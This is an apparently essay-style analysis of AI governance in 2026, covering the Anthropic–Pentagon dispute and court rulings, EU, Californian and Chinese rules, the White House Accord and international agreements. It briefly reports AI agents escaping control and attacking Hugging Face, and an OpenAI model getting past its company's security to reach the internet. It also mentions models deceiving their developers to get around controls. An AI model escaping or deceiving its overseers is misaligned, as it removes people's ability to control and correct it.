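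The clause mattered because the Pentagon's directive allows weapons that choose their targets, if senior officials approve them. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how a model like Claude might identify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. The dispute was about whether to permit such uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department was not publicly known in April to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

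Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought AI would make mass surveillance possible in ways that existing law had not anticipated, and that this surveillance could undermine democratic values. He objected to the weapons mainly because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, so Anthropic was not ruling out arming Claude in the future.

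### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier on security grounds, and stop it from working with the department or its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

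Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have prevented a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for unrelated work such as answering email.

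The formal justification came afterwards, on 2 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk.

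### How quickly the Pentagon found another supplier

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The department had already given Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts of up to $200 million each in July 2025, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. Hegseth had also told Amodei that "many other vendors" had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

The Pentagon could sign a new supplier in a day, but replacing Claude would take longer. Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the department's most widely deployed frontier model, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military offices 180 days to remove it. Anthropic had some leverage during that time, and Trump evidently saw this, because he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

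It is harder to say whether any of Anthropic's limits carried over to its replacement, OpenAI. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it, but OpenAI had just taken his customer. Lin's order does not give the terms of OpenAI's deal, so it is unclear from the order what the safety layer would stop. A contractual ban on lawful autonomous weapons would have needed an exception to Hegseth's January instruction.

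Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google shared Anthropic's view and filed a court brief supporting the company. They acted in a personal capacity, though, and don't decide which contracts their employers sign.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and challenges to each go to a different court. Congress wrote both laws mainly to prevent sabotage, such as malicious code hidden in equipment the government buys, but their wording differs.

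| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it lets the Pentagon do | Exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its information technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Where Anthropic could challenge it | Federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
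| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

An American company that openly argues over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary. Training a product to refuse certain tasks is easier to describe as manipulation, although both laws also refer to sabotage and malicious functions.

**The California ruling** favored Anthropic on nearly every issue. Lin found that § 3252 targets covert acts, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official the rules name. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

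Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

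The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. He concluded that the department was therefore entitled to worry that Claude might not work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

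The two courts interpreted the same incidents very differently. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The evidence about the military operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question about it. Amodei had then told the department that he had no objection.

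Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic means no harm, because a model trained to refuse some tasks might refuse a legitimate one in the middle of an operation. Every supplier's current model has this weakness to some degree, which is why the concession in California matters. If Claude is no riskier than its competitors, the only difference is whether the department trusts Anthropic.

They also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the department had not retaliated when Anthropic campaigned for limits from its founding onward, or when Amodei published a long essay on them in January, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin had already argued that the department had lived with those same terms for two years and acted only when the quarrel became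 public. Amodei announced his refusal in a public statement and the punishment came a day later, so the timing can't show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked it. That makes Lin's evidence from the memo seem stronger, but the majority could point to an ultimatum that was entirely about the contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law did not authorise the designation, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question. At the hearing in May, she had been blunt about Hegseth's decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at that hearing, and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable.

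On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. In the other case, the government had appealed against an injunction Lin issued in March, and both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

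For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. Trump's ban across the rest of the government is blocked. Some contractors may go further than the law requires, since lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

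The government argues that voters choose the people who run a war and do not choose Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but even an occasional phone call would be unworkable in some fights, such as the earlier example in which the ship's crew had 17 seconds.

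Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a reasonable worry, and people who sympathise with Anthropic's limits can test it by imagining a limit they would dislike, such as a company forbidding the use of its software to defend a particular ally.

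Anthropic's supporters answer that sellers routinely attach conditions to their products, and that a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and fears that contractors will no longer know what counts as a risk. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the administration wanted to punish an uncooperative company. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups of outsiders, including former service secretaries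 and retired senior officers, filed briefs for Anthropic, and one person, Thayer, filed for the government.

The claim that elected officials should decide is persuasive about who commands the armed forces but less so about what "lawful" should mean, because as of April Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The limits on autonomous weapons were mostly the department's own, so "any lawful use" came close to meaning any use the department approved. The claim is also a much better reason to find another supplier than to blacklist the company. A Lawfare article published soon after the announcement took roughly this view, accepting that Claude raised real questions of reliability for the government but finding serious legal problems with what Hegseth and Trump had done.

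Anthropic's position has its own weakness, because a private contract is a poor way to set rules about killing. The company could not check whether the military obeyed the rule, could drop it in the next negotiation, and had no say over what its competitors allowed.

Both sides also rely on the fact that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. Rao and Katsas took this as a reason to distrust the supplier, while Amodei took it as a reason to keep the model away from weapons. If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust a supplier's updates, it is hard to see why Claude or a similar model from another supplier would be predictable enough to choose whom to kill.

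### When the buyer can punish restraint

One supplier's refusal can restrict a buyer only if the other suppliers refuse too. Suppose the three other companies with Pentagon contracts had each decided independently, with a 70 per cent chance of insisting on Anthropic's limits. All three would have insisted about a third of the time, so the Pentagon would have found a willing supplier about two times in three. Companies that had watched Anthropic lose the Pentagon's business would probably have been less than 70 per cent likely to insist on the same limits.

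The Pentagon also went beyond ending its own business with Anthropic. That agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high figure, but most of the threatened loss clearly came from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

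Here a government punished a company for keeping a restraint, using tools similar to the export controls and loss of market access described earlier as responses to cheating. In the first payoff table, a company that keeps its limits while others drop theirs gets 1, and a powerful buyer can lower that payoff. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the example may discourage other suppliers from keeping limits even if Anthropic eventually wins.

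Anthropic did not give way, however. Lin's injunction suspended most of the measures within a month, so nobody knows whether the company would have held out if all of them had stayed in force. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government also wanted Anthropic's help in other areas. That month White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. A supplier whose product nobody else could match had some protection that an ordinary supplier would lack.

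Anthropic therefore kept its policy, but this did little to restrain the Pentagon, which could turn to other companies for whatever Anthropic withheld. Limits on use are especially easy to get around this way, because the buyer needs only one willing seller. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to test its models less, train them faster or let them do more of its research, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether a company can keep checks on how it develops AI. Customers usually have little reason to object to those checks unless they delay a product the customers are waiting for.

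The dispute also involved a single, unusually powerful customer, led by officials who openly disliked the company's politics. Hospitals and banks can't blacklist a supplier, and many of them may prefer one that refuses risky uses. A different government could use the same buying power to promote oversight, by buying models only from companies that let outsiders check theirs.

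## Have governments kept oversight rules for advanced AI that other countries lack?

The Pentagon used its buying power to punish one company for setting limits, but a government can also make limits compulsory for every company in its jurisdiction. The European Union, California and China have adopted binding rules despite the usual objection that foreign rivals without such rules will pull ahead. None of them has withdrawn the parts that cover the most capable models. The US federal government withdrew a binding rule in January 2025 and has since relied mostly on companies' promises.

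### What Europe delayed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One set of rules covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in jobs where a mistake can seriously harm someone. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in surgery. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the makers of such systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The person in charge must be able to:

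- understand what the system can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay alert to the habit of trusting a machine too much
- ignore or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar

This is close to the meaningful human control that most states wanted for weapons. For software that recognises faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can get exceptions. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that some systems should have built-in limits they cannot override. The twenty-second approvals that Israeli officers described would be hard to defend under these rules. But the Act exempts AI used purely for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armies do not have to follow the rules for such systems.

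Another set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a company used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. The company must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among the risks. The duty to oversee these models falls on the companies that build them and does not come from Article 14.

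In 2026 the EU changed the dates for the first set but not for the second:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 for sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
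| The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

### The reasons for the delay

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites late technical standards and member states that were slow to name enforcement authorities as reasons. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the same reasons and adds that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

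The standards were late. The Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), they had published one standard by October 2026. But the Commission hasn't requested such standards for general-purpose models, and nobody has written any, yet it kept to the timetable for those models by using a voluntary code of practice instead. The missing standards therefore made a delay convenient but not unavoidable.

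Foreign competition was part of the background. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) presents simpler rules in general as the key to Europe's "long-term competitiveness". The regulation itself cites competitiveness as a reason to help companies that have to follow several laws at once. The European Union did not claim that American or Chinese companies would win unless it postponed Article 14. Still, the changes suggest an economic motive, since the delayed rules apply to many European manufacturers and employers, while the rules that were not delayed apply mainly to a few American companies.

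Some of the changes will outlast the delay. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A CV-sorting program sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years. The Act's main high-risk rules no longer cover AI in machinery, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the law on machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, and object that voluntary standards can't fill the gap in the meantime.

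The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is nearly right that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, but the EU did weaken one requirement. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This matters for oversight because a person who doesn't understand a system can't make good use of its stop button.

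The EU also banned AI that makes images of child abuse or sexual images of people without their consent, and gave its AI Office more power to inspect and fine. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

### Why the rules for frontier models survived in Europe

An army that accepts a rule on autonomous weapons restrains itself but not its enemies. By contrast, the EU's AI Act binds any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so dropping the rules would not give European companies an advantage over foreign ones in Europe. It might help them elsewhere by lowering their compliance costs, but large American developers that want European customers have to meet the same requirements.

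The penalties are large enough to matter. The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The EU's code of practice sets out most of what a developer has to do in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part on who inside a company answers for large-scale risks. A company has to assign four jobs: overseeing risk from the top, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and checking that the arrangement works. It must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the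 law.

The Act may not cover models that companies use internally for AI research, where competition among them is strongest. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and its preamble excludes a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model doing AI research, and officials could answer that the research leads to a product. No court has settled the question.

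### California's law and the attempts to override it

The strictest American law on frontier AI is a state law, California's SB 53. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

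California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage in one incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or escapes its developer's control. The plan must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around the people overseeing it, and on this point the law is clearer than Europe's.

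SB 53 mainly holds companies to their own published plans, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't set a level of safety or require a person to approve anything. A company can still rewrite its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause just as it did in February.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

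Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like this one, citing foreign competition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 order, President Trump described the country as being in a race with its adversaries and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, quoted his adviser David Sacks as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and saying that winning the AI race meant removing obstacles created by state legislatures. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulator. As of July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted.

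A better argument for a federal override than the race with China is that fifty states could pass fifty conflicting laws, and a company can't train a different model for each. But that is a reason for a single national rule, and the administration's proposal would remove the state rules without creating a comparable national one.

### The White House Accord

The federal government had a modest rule of its own under President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to share safety test results with it. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, and three days later he issued a replacement that made America's "global AI dominance" the goal. This is the clearest case of a government dropping an oversight requirement and giving rivalry as the reason.

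Some testing has resumed voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to test before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government did not publish the framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected to this secrecy in a coalition letter. The review can't reassure Beijing or American voters if they haven't seen its terms.

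On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.

The Accord is voluntary. It creates no legal duty and no penalty, and a company can stop complying whenever it likes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It asks for four layers of checks:

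1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

This looks much like the European code's four jobs. A company that already follows the code would need to change little to accept much of the Accord, which may be one reason the companies agreed so easily. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who wants a law, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting their responsibility. The Accord's text allows that laws may eventually follow.

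In early December the companies and the government agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house group that checks whether models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
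| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The companies write those standards themselves, and the audits have no deadline. When Europe's standards were similarly late, it postponed its law. The American companies are going ahead without the standards, which is easier because nobody can be fined.

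The dates still make the pledges easier to track than most voluntary promises. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met.

### China's rules

China requires more than the US federal government does before a chatbot reaches the public, although people who want looser rules in the West often assume that Chinese companies face none. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works as a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

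Under the technical standard behind these assessments, people must review at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. They must also check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, of which 90 per cent must pass. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to get through the assessment. Most of the faults it lists concern content, starting with anything that offends "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, infringement of people's rights and inaccuracy.

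Other Chinese rules mention human control more directly. Regulations from 2022 on recommendation algorithms require companies to have a way for people to intervene in what the software shows. Rules on AI-generated images, voices and text require companies to review what users put in and what comes out by "technical or manual means", so a company can leave the review entirely to software. Since December 2023, China has also required an outside expert review, in addition to review by an institution's own ethics committee, before anyone develops highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that endanger safety or health. As written, this requirement applies at an earlier stage of research than anything in the AI Act.

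The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore let AI run its research without breaking the measures, much as one in San Francisco could. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is only advice.

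China has also softened its rules. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures covered research and development as well as public services, but the final version, three months later, left out research and development. The government planned to submit a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan. The Interim Measures do not cite foreign rivals as the reason for softer rules, though they encourage innovation and call for equal weight on development and security.

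China does have AI rules, despite claims to the contrary, but they offer only limited reassurance. Its checks delay a product's release and can stop it, which removes some of the advantage that Western companies fear. However, they were designed chiefly to control what a chatbot tells the public, and a model could pass all of them while being very good at evading its developers. Outsiders also can't see how strictly officials apply them to a company that the state wants to succeed.

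### Agreements between countries

The United States and China have cooperated in one small way. During the Chinese leadership's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei supports the hotline. In his November essay, he argued for keeping export controls alongside such cooperation and said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

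A hotline requires little trust, but it is useful only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Calls on an AI hotline could also go unanswered, and the two governments would have to agree on which failures of a private company's software justify a call.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had promised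 at the White House six weeks earlier to use outside auditors, so they evidently did not object to outside auditing itself.

The American absence was predictable. In February, the White House had announced its "rejection of global governance" of AI in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States against, to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI that can only advise.

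On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks by late 2027, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Only governments can negotiate such a framework.

These efforts compare with the weapons talks as follows:

| | Who takes part | Binding? | Can one state block it? |
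|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons talks under the CCW | 128 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Left open until at least 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 27 states, and companies that sell there | Yes | No |
| US-China hotline | Two states | No | Either can stop answering |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | No | No, because the unwilling stay out |
| Guterres's framework | Potentially all UN members | Undecided | Depends on where states negotiate |

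The EU could pass a binding law because its members had already given up their individual vetoes over such laws. Passing one requires a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. No world body can legislate on AI in this way. The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty's text by vote, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. At a UN conference in 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

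A framework without the United States and China would have the same weakness, since their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. But if the framework needed their consent, either country could block agreement, as Russia did in Geneva in November, when the CCW talks ended without a promise to negotiate binding rules on weapons.

Guterres set a similar deadline in 2023, when he called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and states missed it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the new deadline.

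## Where does the comparison with weapons break down?

Guterres set similar deadlines for weapons and for AI, treating the two problems alike. They have enough in common to make that reasonable, but they differ in who gets hurt when a system goes wrong, who is competing, whose law applies and what a human check involves. Some of these differences make oversight of frontier AI easier to keep than control of weapons, and others make it harder.

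### Who gets hurt

An autonomous weapon that goes wrong in war is usually far from its owner and close to the enemy and to civilians, so an army that cares little about enemy civilians can tolerate many errors before it suffers from them. A frontier model, by contrast, spends its first months on its developer's computers, alongside the company's code and research. If it gets out of control there, the developer is the most exposed to harm. This gives companies a selfish reason to keep oversight and moves them towards the second payoff table, in which a company that drops oversight while its rivals keep it hurts itself.

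The incidents of 2026 only partly fit the distinction between weapons, which endanger an enemy, and advanced AI, which endangers its own developer. In September an OpenAI model got past the company's security to reach the internet, but the agents that escaped control in July attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. Weapons can also harm their own side, as Patriot batteries did in 2003 when they shot down allied aircraft.

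A company may be the first to suffer from an accident and still not bear most of the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could gain $10 billion by dropping its checks, at a 1 per cent risk of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. It can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, half of what it would gain. The expected loss to the world is $50 billion. A start-up worth $5 billion would have even less reason to hold back.

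The people who run these companies would also suffer in a worldwide disaster, whatever happened to their shares, but that won't restrain someone who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway. The leading American companies are closely matched, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which such competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can even raise the risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems. If safety work halves the chance of an accident from 2 per cent per release to 1 per cent, and the company then releases three times as often, its total risk rises to about 3 per cent.

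### How many competitors there are

Almost any government might be able to afford autonomous weapons. Aguirre estimated in 2020 that factories could soon make small drones, each able to find and kill one person, for about $100 apiece. He assumed that half would fail and that delivery would double the cost, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Nobody has tested that estimate in a war, but many small states could pay even ten times that price. A rule on such weapons would have to hold among dozens of governments, and some armed groups would ignore it.

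Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, because it takes so many advanced chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. An agreement among so few developers is much easier to reach and monitor.

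However, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and can usually remove its safeguards. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and elaborate plants, and argues that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads so cheaply. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led the open-weight models in an independent ranking. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, whatever rules governments later agree on.

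The cost of running AI models is also falling. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Lower running costs add users much faster than they add companies able to train a new leading model.

The small number of competitors therefore makes the most capable systems easier to oversee, though this advantage is temporary for any particular ability. If the leading companies check a dangerous new ability carefully, they give everyone else time to prepare before open-weight models have it too. There is hardly any such period for drones, because many states can already build them.

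### One statute for rival companies

Congress could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with a single law, and courts could punish any that broke it, whereas no single legislature has authority over the American, Russian and Chinese armies. This is probably the biggest advantage of AI oversight over weapons control, and the European Union and California have already used it to some extent. The US federal government has not, so American companies that want to slow down together have to arrange it among themselves.

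Antitrust law makes cooperation between AI companies risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge others by their overall effect on competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reviews the forms that cooperation might take. A promise to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold could count as an agreement to restrict output. Joint testing and shared incident reports carry less legal risk, but they could pass on commercially sensitive information. Felstead notes that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies even if they would win.

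Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had justified by saying that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

In September 2026 the possibility became a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (ABC News, 2026) reports the claim that the four companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are four consumers who built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

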